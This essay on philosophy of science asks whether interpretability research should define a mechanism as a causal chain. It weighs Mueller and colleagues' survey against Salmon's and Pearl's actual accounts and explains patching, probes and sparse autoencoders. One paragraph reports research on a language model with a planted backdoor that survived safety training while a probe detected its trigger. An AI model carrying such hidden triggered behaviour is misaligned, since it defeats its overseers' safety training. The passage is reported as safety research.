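# Must a mechanism be a causal chain? Causal definitions of mechanism and the practice of mechanistic interpretability

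## What is the disagreement about mechanisms in interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on large amounts of data. Developers choose the procedure but not what the network learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading the parameters. Researchers therefore look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, such as how a language model picks the right form of a verb or why it refuses a request, but they disagree about what a mechanism is.

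In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues propose settling the disagreement by adopting the causality literature's definition of a mechanism. They write that this literature defines a mechanism as "a causal chain from cause X to effect Y", citing Wesley Salmon (1984), a philosopher who tied scientific explanation to causal structure, and Judea Pearl (2009), a computer scientist who writes causal systems as sets of equations. They say that interpretability researchers do not hold themselves to this definition, and think that doing so would make the field's main challenge more precise. That challenge would be to reverse-engineer the algorithm behind a model's behaviour, where "algorithm" means a task-specific causal graph that explains how the model performs the task.

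In a preprint of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) gave the same definition of a mechanism but did not cite Salmon or Pearl for it. They equated an algorithm with a "complete" causal graph of how a model will generalise, and they called their subject causal interpretability. The published version refers to a causal graph for one task instead of a complete one, and it describes mechanistic interpretability as a whole as the extraction of causal graphs.

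### One path or the whole graph

The published passage starts with a chain and ends with a graph, but the survey defines the two differently. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect and the arrows never form a loop. A causal chain is a connected path in such a graph.

In the causal chain X → A → Y, where A equals X and Y equals three times A, raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 3. If an experimenter holds A at 0 while raising X, Y stays at 0, because X affects Y only through A. In a system with two paths, X → A → Y and X → B → Y, where A equals X, B equals twice X, and Y is the sum of A and B, raising X from 0 to 1 also raises Y from 0 to 3. But if the experimenter holds A at 0, Y still rises to 2 through B. Someone who called X → A → Y the mechanism would describe a real sequence of causes and effects but leave out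 the path that produces two thirds of the increase in Y. Neither path alone would show that Y depends on A and B together.

A generous reader could take "chain" as shorthand for everything between X and Y. That is probably close to what Mueller and colleagues mean, since they discuss graphs for the rest of the survey. Still, the two readings set different standards for when research is finished. Under the literal reading, a researcher is done after following one path from input to output, while under the broader reading, the researcher must also account for the other paths and how they join.

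### What is inside a language model

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the others and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

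Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field with AI safety in view, write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving aside a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the two parts of layer k added. The sum is convenient, because a researcher can ask what one term contributed. The terms are not independent, though. Every layer computes its contribution from the sum so far, so a change to an early term alters the later ones as well.

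Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, and a neuron is a single entry in an activation vector. The computation graph is the full record of operations from input to output. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is by definition a full causal graph of how the network turns inputs into outputs. Interpretability researchers therefore start with a full causal graph, which people who study brains or economies do not have. But the graph is far too large for anyone to follow, so their work is to map parts of it onto a small causal graph that a person can understand.

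In a transformer, all the information that gets from input to output must pass through each layer's complete output. If an experimenter replaces one layer's complete output with the one from a different text, the model makes exactly the prediction it would have made for that text. So "input → layer 10 → output" is a true causal chain in any transformer with more than ten layers. It fits the chain definition for every behaviour the model has, but it doesn't explain any of them.

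Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding. They also judge a mediator (a variable through which a cause affects an outcome) by how little of the network the explanation needs, how many inputs it covers, how specific it is to the behaviour being explained, and how faithful it is to the full network. When the aim is to explain, they also ask that people be able to understand it. These criteria exclude the trivial chain, which the definition of a mechanism as a chain allows.

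### How researchers look inside

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers; an observer could learn very little from its activity alone. Instead of studying single neurons, researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The network often represents a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons.

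An experimenter can test whether a component or feature matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes its contribution by setting its value to zero or, better, to its average over many texts, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and a neuron's resting value may be something else. But ablation is crude. Removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make a model worse at choosing "is" over "are" after "dog", yet the experimenter would learn almost nothing about how the model handles grammatical agreement.

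Patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. In the survey's example the two inputs are "The key" and "The keys", and the quantity of interest, m, is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". The experimenter runs the model on "The keys", stores the output of one component, then runs it on "The key" with the stored value put in. Suppose m is 0.6 in the ordinary run and 0.2 in the patched one. The difference, 0.4, is the indirect effect of the component:

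IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x),

where V is the component, v its ordinary value, v′ the value from the other input, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. Since only grammatical number differs between the two inputs, the test picks out components sensitive to number. It will miss any component that the task needs but that behaves the same way in both runs.

Two other common tools involve no intervention. A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a short history of the field and its vocabulary, recall that without proper experimental design many probing methods appeared to extract more information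 from random vectors than from trained ones. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that claims about models that reason in their internal states instead of in words still treat what an observer can decode as if it were the mechanism.

Even a very good probe does not establish whether the state it detects causes the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. A simple probe distinguished triggered cases from untriggered ones with a score above 99 per cent on a standard measure of discrimination. But detecting the state did not remove the behaviour, which had survived standard safety training.

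A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e) from an activation vector h, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then approximates h as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Each entry of f is a candidate feature. The W's and b's are learned in training, which rewards close reconstruction and an f that is mostly zeros. Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational because nothing in this procedure tests whether a feature influences what the model does next.

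They also explain why people use it anyway. A researcher using a probe or an alignment test has to guess in advance what the model represents, and the guess may be wrong. One team studying a transformer trained on the board game Othello assumed that it tracked black and white pieces. Another team later found that it tracked "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", which swap colors every turn.

Mueller and colleagues are inconsistent in their survey about whether work with such tools counts as mechanistic. In the introduction, they treat mechanistic interpretability as equivalent to extracting causal graphs. In two footnotes, they include any study that aims to understand a model through its internal components or representations, and they reserve the term "causal interpretability" for studies that intervene. A probing study without interventions therefore meets the second definition but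 not the first.

Perhaps the footnotes describe how people use the term, and the introduction describes how the authors want it used. The complaint that the field fails to enforce a causal definition makes sense only if the field includes work that the definition excludes. But the footnotes are worded as the authors' own definition, and the authors' practical advice also fits the broader version, since they recommend methods like sparse autoencoders as a starting point for researchers who have no hypothesis yet. The most workable reading is that the causal definition governs what a finished explanation must contain but doesn't restrict the tools researchers use to search for one.

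### Four uses of one word

The looseness is older than the survey. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research:

- the narrow technical use, for work that discovers causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations;
- the broad technical use, for any work that describes a model's internals;
- the narrow cultural use, for work by members of a particular research community;
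- the broad cultural use, for all interpretability research, on language models above all.

A plain probing study is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote it.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in 2020 in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. He later said he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. This contrast was clear to people who studied image models. But when researchers extended the work to language models in 2021, the name no longer distinguished a method, because others in that field had for years been training probes, studying single neurons and checking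 their findings by intervention.

On Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the term "mechanistic" came to identify a group of people. Many newcomers had come from outside the field, often out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums that the older community did not read. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and said that the field "feels distinct". He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that used the technique to edit facts in a model. Later, as the term attracted money and students, researchers from the older community adopted it too, and it spread to the whole subject.

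Saphra and Wiegreffe, like Mueller and colleagues, trace the narrow technical use of "mechanism" to causality, but they define a causal mechanism as a function, governed by lawlike regularities, that transforms some variables of a causal model into others. Under this definition, X → A → Y contains two mechanisms, one that turns X into A and one that turns A into Y. Under the chain definition, the entire route is a single mechanism. The two accounts therefore disagree about what the word refers to even in this simple case, although both appeal to the causality literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention a still narrower usage, in which an explanation must cover the complete path from input to output. They cite the preprint by Mueller and colleagues as one of the works that advocate this usage, and say that it had not caught on widely.

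### Definitions in current use

Barez and colleagues offer the most recent attempt at a common vocabulary. They use "mechanism" for "the organisation of model activations, their representational units, or the transformations applied to them", so far as these together produce a particular behaviour. This definition doesn't mention a chain, and it allows a mechanism to consist in how things are arranged as well as in the order in which they occur. They define a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph, and it can serve as a description of the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues instead treat the causal graph as what researchers are trying to find.

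Barez and colleagues include causation mainly as a requirement on evidence. Their statement of scope requires mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims with interventions such as ablation, patching or steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction). A plain probe does not qualify, but it can become mechanistic if someone uses the direction it finds to intervene on the model. This is stricter than the footnotes of Mueller and colleagues. A few pages later, though, Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model through its internal computations in relation to its behaviour, without requiring interventions. Both surveys therefore give one definition of the field that includes causal evidence and another that does not.

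Other recent papers add further definitions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a mechanism as a connected structure that causes a phenomenon through the interaction of its parts, and a directed graph can represent this structure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) splits the field into two phases and reserves the name "mechanistic interpretability" for the phase after circuit discovery, so locating the responsible part of the network does not count as mechanistic interpretability under this usage.

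### Three separate questions

Part of the disagreement is about the word "mechanism", which could stay vague without much harm. But Mueller and colleagues also propose a rule for research, and they support it with a claim about what the word means in another literature. Their proposal mixes three questions together.

The historical question is whether Salmon and Pearl defined a mechanism as a causal chain. We can answer it by reading their texts. This is worth checking because the survey cites no page for either of them, and the definition was in the preprint before their names were attached to it.

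Another question, a philosophical one, is what a mechanism is. Salmon and Pearl do not settle this, even if the survey reports them correctly. The definitions above contain three candidates: a path of causes and effects, a function that turns causes into effects, and an organised arrangement of parts.

The remaining, practical question is what interpretability researchers should have to show before they claim to have found a mechanism. The answers to the other two questions do not settle this one. A strict standard may be sensible even if the field adopts it because of a misremembered citation, and researchers may reasonably reject a standard that every philosopher accepts if it is too hard to meet. They can also argue for causal evidence without calling a mechanism a "chain". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), anyone who tries to reverse-engineer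 a transformer makes causal commitments, knowingly or not, and should tell readers which variables they posit and which interventions define the causal relations among them. The same paper notes an opposing move towards "pragmatic" interpretability, whose advocates would rather improve a model on measurable proxy tasks than explain its behaviour from its internals. The definition of a mechanism, causal or otherwise, matters little to them.

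## Did Salmon define a mechanism as a causal chain?

Mueller and colleagues cite Salmon's 1984 book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. Salmon wrote it against Carl Hempel, who had argued that scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and initial conditions. Some bad explanations satisfy this rule. For example, John Jones has taken his wife's birth control pills all year, and no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so Jones did not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills don't explain why Jones did not become pregnant.

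Salmon first tried to keep such cases out with statistics, since taking the pills doesn't change a man's probability of becoming pregnant. By 1984 he had decided that explanation needs causes as well. Hempel had said that we explain events by showing "that they fit into a nomic nexus", meaning a web of laws. According to Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, Salmon proposed showing "how they fit into a causal nexus" instead.

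### Moving balls and moving spots of light

Salmon built his causal nexus out of processes. A process is anything that keeps a fairly constant character along a continuous path through space and time, such as a baseball in flight or a pulse of light. Shadows also fit this definition, so he needed a way to distinguish processes that carry causal influence from those that only seem to.

Salmon's standard example was a spotlight rotating at the centre of a round building. Each pulse of light that travels from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, while the bright spot that sweeps around the wall is a pseudo-process. If the lamp rotated fast enough and the wall were far enough away, the spot would move faster than light. This wouldn't contradict relativity, because nobody could use the spot to send anything from one part of the wall to another.

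Salmon's test, which he took from Hans Reichenbach, was whether a process can transmit a mark. A process transmits a mark from A to B if the mark is present at A, at B and at every point between them, with no further intervention on the way. If someone holds a red filter in the path of a pulse, the pulse turns red and stays red until it reaches the wall. If someone holds the filter right at the wall, the spot turns red there but is white again as soon as it has passed the filter.

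Processes carry influence, and interactions introduce changes. An interaction is a crossing of two processes that changes both of them in ways that last beyond the crossing. A collision that leaves two cars with bent fenders is an interaction. Two beams of light that cross distort each other where they overlap but then continue as before, so their crossing is not an interaction.

Salmon also described forks, in which one cause has two effects. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance:

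P(A and B) > P(A) P(B).

In a conjunctive fork, a common cause C accounts for the whole of this excess, so that A and B are independent given C:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C).

In an interactive fork, some of the correlation remains even given the common cause C. Phil Dowe's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Processes*, gives the example of a pool table on which the cue ball will almost certainly drop into one pocket if the eight ball goes into another. The player's stroke is the common cause of both outcomes. But even if we know she has made the stroke, learning where one ball went helps us predict where the other went, because the collision links their movements.

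On this theory, we explain an event by locating it in the network of these processes and interactions. Salmon treated an event as filling a small region of space and time, and he distinguished two kinds of explanation. An etiological explanation describes the relevant processes and interactions in the event's past, and so shows why it occurred. A constitutive explanation describes "the internal causal mechanisms" within the region that give the event its character. When a ball breaks a window, the etiological explanation includes the bat, the ball's flight and the impact, while the constitutive explanation covers what happens within the glass as it shatters.

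Both kinds of question arise for a language model. Someone who asks why the model produced "is" may want to know which earlier computations led to it, or what the model's handling of grammatical agreement consists in. Campaner (2013), in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, points out that Carl Craver, a leading theorist of mechanisms as organised wholes, took the idea of constitutive explanation from Salmon but criticised him for attending only to etiological explanation.

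### Why Salmon gave up marks

Nancy Cartwright found a counterexample to the mark test. Suppose that someone puts a red lens on the rotating lamp a few nanoseconds before someone else holds the red filter at the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red all the way round, with no further intervention at the wall. It seems to have transmitted a mark, although it is the standard example of something that can't. Salmon responded by adding the condition that the spot would have stayed white without the filter. The spot fails this condition because the new lens would have turned it red anyway.

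The repair made Salmon's theory depend on counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that "the counterfactuals are the heart of the theory" and that Salmon could in principle drop the processes and interactions. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, reaches the same conclusion about the 1984 version, since its definitions of a transmitted mark and of an interaction both refer to what a process would have done. Salmon found this unwelcome because he wanted causation to be an objective physical matter and thought that the truth of a counterfactual depends too much on context.

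The counterfactual condition doesn't even exclude every shadow. A truck drives along a sunny road and hits an overhanging branch, which dents its roof. The truck's shadow changes shape where it meets the branch and keeps the new shape afterwards. Without the branch, it would have kept its old shape. So the shadow passes the whole test and counts as a causal process.

Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, therefore stopped defining causal processes by marks and adopted a proposal by Dowe. He now said that causal processes can transmit marks because they already transmit a conserved quantity, such as momentum or electric charge. He still considered marking a good way to trace a causal process, as when scientists follow a radioactive tracer. Patching a language model is a similar procedure, and on Salmon's later view a positive result would be evidence of a causal connection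 but would not constitute it.

After some changes of detail, Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, settled on three definitions, which use the term "world line" for the path of an object through space and time:

- a causal interaction is a crossing of world lines at which a conserved quantity passes from one to another;
- a causal process is the world line of an object that transmits a nonzero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment of its history;
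- a process transmits a conserved quantity between A and B if and only if it has a fixed amount of it at A, at B and at every stage between, and no interaction between them exchanges that quantity.

Dowe's own version does not define transmission. It defines a causal process as the world line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. Salmon thought this was too weak because of the illuminated wall. The strip of wall that the spot passes over has energy at every moment, but only because the lamp keeps supplying it, so nothing travels along the strip. Dowe replied that a series of different patches of wall is not one object. Salmon objected that this reply relies on a notion of sameness over time that Dowe does not analyse.

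In 1994 Salmon had required invariant quantities, which have the same value for every observer, instead of conserved ones, which stay constant over time. Electric charge is both, but momentum is only conserved, since a moving train has no momentum relative to its passengers but does relative to someone beside the track. Salmon returned to conserved quantities because of Hitchcock's example of a shadow moving across a metal plate with an even electric charge. The shaded part of the plate always has the same charge, so it seems to transmit charge. Salmon replied that where two processes with a conserved quantity overlap, their amounts must add up. If the shaded part were carrying charge along, the charge at each place would rise as the shadow arrived and fall as it left, but it stays constant.

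### How far "chain" fits

Salmon did hold that a statistical relation explains nothing without a connecting causal process. His example is a businesswoman who usually takes the 8:00 bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On days when she takes the 7:00 bus, she meets a colleague from another site and finds freshly brewed coffee. Taking the early bus is a good predictor of both the colleague and the coffee, but no process runs from her boarding the bus to the brewing of the coffee, so the bus cannot be their common cause. The common cause is an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before. Mueller and colleagues are close to Salmon insofar as they want researchers to show how a cause reaches its effect instead of reporting that the two go together.

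They are much further from Salmon's use of the word "mechanism". In a passage from the 1984 book that Campaner quotes, he says causal processes "are the physical mechanisms" responsible for what we want to explain. Looking back on the book ten years later, he called processes and interactions together "the basic causal mechanisms". On this usage, the ball's flight and its collision with the window are each a mechanism, and the route from bat to window contains several. This is closer to Saphra and Wiegreffe's usage, which counts each step separately, than to the survey's. Salmon built his theory on processes, production and propagation, and defined those. Campaner adds that he did not begin from a single precise definition of mechanism.

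On Salmon's account, the structure that explains an event includes every relevant process and interaction in the event's past, so it is a chain only in simple cases. If two routes lead from X to Y, both belong in the explanation, and a structure that forks is not a chain. Constitutive explanation is even less like a chain, because it cites the event's internal mechanisms, which do not lead up to the event.

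Salmon also meant his definitions to be neutral about which end of a process is the cause, whereas a chain "from cause X to effect Y" runs one way. When Dowe pointed out that the phrase "from A to B" in the 1994 definition of transmission implied a direction, Salmon changed it to "between A and B". He wanted to establish causal direction separately, using forks or the increase of entropy.

Valentino and Freitas (2022), also writing in artificial intelligence, describe Salmon's view more accurately in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*. On their account, he holds that an explanation fits an event into a causal nexus, either by giving some of the event's causes or by describing the mechanism underlying it. The "chain" in the survey may have come from the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of causation is counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues introduce causal chains through Lewis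 just before they define a mechanism. They are wrong that Salmon defined a mechanism as a causal chain, but they keep his requirement that something must connect the cause to the effect.

### The chalk on the cue ball

A causal connection may still be a poor explanation. Hitchcock imagines a pool player whose cue stick leaves a spot of blue chalk on the cue ball as she strikes it, and the cue ball then knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. Salmon's network correctly includes both collisions and the movements of both balls, but it doesn't show that the cue ball's momentum mattered and the blue spot did not. Both began at the same stroke and travelled along the same path, and both are marks in Salmon's 1984 sense. Salmon had criticised Hempel for allowing irrelevant factors into explanations, and Hitchcock argues that Salmon's own account allows them too.

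Salmon accepted most of this. He wrote that his network was like a map of a telephone system that shows the lines and connections but nothing about the messages. He thought conserved quantities helped, because with them he could at least specify what the processes transmit. For example, if a baseball and a nitrogen molecule strike a window at almost the same moment, only the baseball carries enough momentum to account for the flying glass.

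This helps only to a limited extent, because chalk has mass, so the blue spot brings a conserved quantity of its own, and a scientist still has to find out whether it makes a difference. James Woodward, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, objects more generally that we can't tell from the feature that makes a process causal which of its features matter to the outcome. Dowe tried to answer this by requiring a series of interactions that link the particular quantities. If someone gives a rolling steel ball an electric charge and it then hits another ball, the charge is irrelevant, because no interaction turns the change in charge into a change in momentum. Dowe hopes to treat the chalk the same way, but admits that someone would first have to translate "chalking the ball" into a statement about conserved quantities, and that this is complicated.

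Salmon's better answer was to bring statistics back. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B, against background conditions A, if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not-C).

Windows often break when baseballs hit them, but very seldom when only air molecules or the players' shouts do. Salmon concluded that an explanation needs statistical relevance as well as a connecting process, and admitted that he had neglected statistical relevance. That seems right, but it leaves much less of the explanation to the causal chain. A researcher who has traced the route from the cue stick to the pocket must still vary the chalk and the momentum separately to find out which one matters.

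The same problem arises throughout a transformer, because the residual stream carries a lot of information at once. The vector at the word "keys" may carry the plural, the spelling and the position of the word along the same route. A researcher who shows that this route leads to the model's choice of "are" still doesn't know which of that information affects the choice. To find out, she needs a contrast like the one between "The key" and "The keys".

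### Causes that work by removing something

In many ordinary cases of causation, no process runs from the cause to the effect. A gardener kills a plant by not watering it, but the omission sends nothing to the plant. A player bumps a pool table, and a ball that was heading for the pocket misses. The ball's failure to go in is not an event that a process could reach. If these are cases of causation, then causation does not require a connecting process, and theories like Salmon's and Dowe's are wrong about what causation is.

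Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, answers that they are not cases of causation. He calls them quasi-causation and gives them their own analysis. An event A prevented B if A occurred, B did not, and there was some x such that

- A interacted with the process due to x, and
- if A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

The player's bump interacted with the rolling ball, and without the bump the ball would have rolled into the pocket. The only genuine causation here is between the bump and the ball's path. The claim about the pocket is a truth about what would have happened without the bump.

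Double prevention combines two such steps: one event prevents another that would itself have prevented the outcome. A very small network shows how it works:

b = ReLU(1 − 2a)
y = ReLU(1 − b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. When a is 0, b is 1 and y is 0. When a is 1, the sum inside the first bracket is −1, so b is 0 and y is 1. Raising a from 0 to 1 therefore raises y from 0 to 1, by silencing b. If an experimenter holds b at 1 while raising a, y stays at 0.

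In the sense Mueller and colleagues use, a → b → y is a causal chain, and all of a's effect on y passes through b. But b contributes nothing to y once a has silenced it. The constant 1 in the first equation would switch b on, but a cancels that constant. If b were on, it would cancel the constant in the second equation and keep y at 0. With b silenced, y gets its value from its own constant. If we treat each unit's activity as an event and its silence as the absence of one, then a prevents b, which would have prevented y. On Dowe's view, a quasi-causes y but does not cause it.

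This would be a strange thing for an interpretability researcher to say, because negative weights are ordinary in trained networks, and a definition of mechanism that left out silencing would leave out much of what networks do. Dowe would not ask researchers to change their habits. He thinks the distinction between causes and quasi-causes matters only in metaphysics, since both raise the chances of their effects, serve as evidence for them and give people a way to bring them about. He also admits that people often can't tell which they are dealing with. For example, holding someone's head under water seems plainly to cause her death, but it works by preventing her from getting oxygen.

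Jonathan Schaffer turns Dowe's first concession against him, arguing that if quasi-causation does everything we want from causation in explanation, decision and inference, it is the better candidate for the name "causation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Schaffer also objects to Dowe that his theory describes causation only in the actual world, while Dowe's account of prevention depends on causation in situations that never arose. Schaffer's argument is stronger, at least for neural networks. A researcher studying the small network wants to know whether y depends on a, and whether it does so through b. She learns both by intervening, regardless of whether anything flowed from one unit to the next.

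What counts as an absence also depends on how we write the network down. If we define c as 1 − b, then c rises from 0 to 1 as a does, and y equals c. The same function now looks like two ordinary steps in which a switches c on and c switches y on. Dowe could reply that some physical fact determines which events are really there. But the equations don't contain that fact, so we would have to examine the machine to find it.

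### Activations and the chip

An activation is a number, so it has no momentum, mass or charge and can't be a causal process by the 1997 definitions. The chip that computes it does contain causal processes, since it stores each number as a pattern of electrical states and moves charge to calculate with it. When b is 0, the chip stores that value as a pattern too, and will normally fetch it and calculate with it as it would with a 1, so b's silence is not an absence at the level of the chip.

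But interpretability researchers do not study these physical processes. Salmon held that a charged particle accelerating in an electromagnetic field is a long series of causal processes, broken up by frequent exchanges of photons. The physical history of even one activation would involve an enormous number of these processes and exchanges. They would differ each time an engineer moved the model to another machine, but the researcher's claim about how the model selects "is" or "are" would stay the same.

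Salmon said that practical considerations decide whether we describe something coarsely, as one process, or as a network of many. He wrote that we may care about the paths of individual electrons in a television display, while in geophysics we may treat a comet hitting the earth as a meeting of just two processes. But a comet still has momentum when its details are left out, whereas an activation has no conserved quantity at any level of detail. John Norton has warned that the theory becomes trivial if people may construct conserved quantities to suit the case, which is a reason not to rely on a number that a network happens to keep constant from layer to layer.

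Psychology and the social sciences raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that nothing in economics or psychology could count as a conservation law, so anyone who extends the theory to them must believe that those fields' causal claims reduce to physics. A defender of Salmon could argue that causal claims about activations also reduce to physics. That may be true, but it would not help a researcher decide whether attention head 5 affects the choice of verb.

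Activations do better on the test in Salmon's 1984 book, which is the one the survey cites. If an experimenter changes the residual stream at an early layer, later layers often still show the change without further intervention. In this respect the stream is unlike the spot on the wall. But it still doesn't fit the definition well, because Salmon had in mind something that would carry on unchanged if left alone, and every layer adds to the stream. Sound waves and electric currents, which depend on their surroundings at every moment, posed a similar problem for the mark theory.

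We can still compare what happened after a change to a network with what would have happened without it. Kitcher took this kind of comparison to be the real content of Salmon's theory, and Salmon spent the next decade trying to remove it from his definition of causation. Even then, Salmon allowed counterfactuals that controlled experiments can test as a way of judging which factors are relevant. A patching experiment tests such a counterfactual. The numbers it compares don't need momentum or charge, only equations like those Pearl uses to state how one variable responds to another.

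## Did Pearl define a mechanism as a causal chain?

Pearl writes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable, and calls the set a structural causal model. Each equation has the form

x_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for the direct causes of the variable x_i, and u_i for anything else that affects it but that the model leaves out. The function f_i is a rule that gives x_i a value for every combination of these inputs. Together, the pa_i determine the causal graph.

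Pearl, in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), uses the example of a student. Let X be whether the student takes a training programme, Z how much homework the student does, and Y the exam result. If the programme affects the result only by way of homework, the model is a chain, X → Z → Y, with three equations:

X = f_X(U_X)
Z = f_Z(X, U_Z)
Y = f_Y(Z, U_Y)

In the book that Mueller and colleagues cite, Pearl takes each equation in such a model to represent one autonomous mechanism. This short chain therefore contains three mechanisms, which determine who enters the programme, how the programme affects homework, and how homework affects the result. Pearl (2007) uses the word in the same way in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, a post on his blog, where he mentions "the mechanism behind each structural equation". Saphra and Wiegreffe's definition is much closer to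 Pearl's usage than the survey's is. On their definition, X → A → Y contains two mechanisms, because they leave out only the equation that sets X.

### Replacing one equation at a time

A mechanism is autonomous if it keeps working the same way when someone overrides the others. Philosophers usually call this property modularity. Pearl relies on it when he defines an intervention. To carry out do(Z = z), we replace the equation for Z with Z = z and leave every other equation unchanged.

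Suppose Z = X and Y = 3Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3X, and observation alone can't distinguish the new pair, Z = X and Y = 3X, from the original. An intervention can. If X is 1 and an experimenter sets Z to 0, the original pair gives Y = 0 and the new pair gives Y = 3. The substitution is valid algebra, but it changes the causal claim, because a structural equation is a claim about what would happen under many different interventions, including ones nobody has carried out.

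The do-operator also distinguishes setting a variable from observing its value. If the training programme is optional, the students who join may be the motivated ones, who would have done more homework anyway. Comparing joiners with non-joiners would then exaggerate the programme's effect on homework, while assigning students at random would not. A probe on a language model only observes a variable, as the comparison of joiners with non-joiners does, whereas a patching experiment sets it.

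### Mechanism as pathway

Pearl's work on mediation analysis gives the survey's reading better support. Mediation analysis studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, and people who do it often call the route a "mechanism". Pearl subtitled his 2012 article *The causal mediation formula* "a guide to the assessment of pathways and mechanisms". In *The Book of Why*, his popular book with Dana Mackenzie, the chapter on mediation is titled "Mediation: The Search for a Mechanism". In the article with the student example, Pearl says mediation analysis aims to find the "causal pathways" that carry a change from a cause to its effect.

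A conference abstract on policy evaluation, *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search*, explicitly defines a causal mechanism as a process in which a treatment influences an outcome both directly and through a mediator. This process is not a chain, because it includes the direct route as well as the mediated one.

Pearl's usage is inconsistent even within this literature. He writes that some policies "enhance or weaken mechanisms or processes", and gives the example of holding a substance in each patient's blood at its current level so that it no longer responds to a stimulus. That would disable the arrow from the stimulus to the substance but leave the arrow from the substance to the patient's health intact, so the mechanism here again looks like a single equation.

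### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the main quantities in mediation analysis, though James Robins and Sander Greenland had described its version of the direct effect in 1992, calling it "pure". Researchers had long measured a direct effect by holding the mediator at a constant, but in a nonlinear system the result depends on which constant they choose. Pearl's definitions let the mediator take the value it would have had naturally.

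Write Y(x, z) for the value of Y when X is x and Z is z, and Z(x) for the value Z takes when X is x. For a change in X from 0 to 1, in a single case,

- the total effect is Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0));
- the natural direct effect is Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0));
- the natural indirect effect is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)).

The direct effect of X on Y is how much Y changes when X changes but Z is kept from responding. The indirect effect is how much Y changes when X stays fixed but Z changes as it would have if X had changed. The effects for a population are the averages of these effects over its members.

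Suppose now that X affects Y both directly and through Z:

Z = X
Y = 2X + 3Z + 4XZ

Y is 0 when X and Z are both 0, 2 when only X is 1, 3 when only Z is 1, and 9 when both are 1. Raising X from 0 to 1 therefore has a total effect of 9. The natural direct effect is 2 and the natural indirect effect is 3. The remaining 4 comes from the term 4XZ, which is zero unless X and Z are both 1, so it belongs to neither path alone. A linear system has no such term, so its direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

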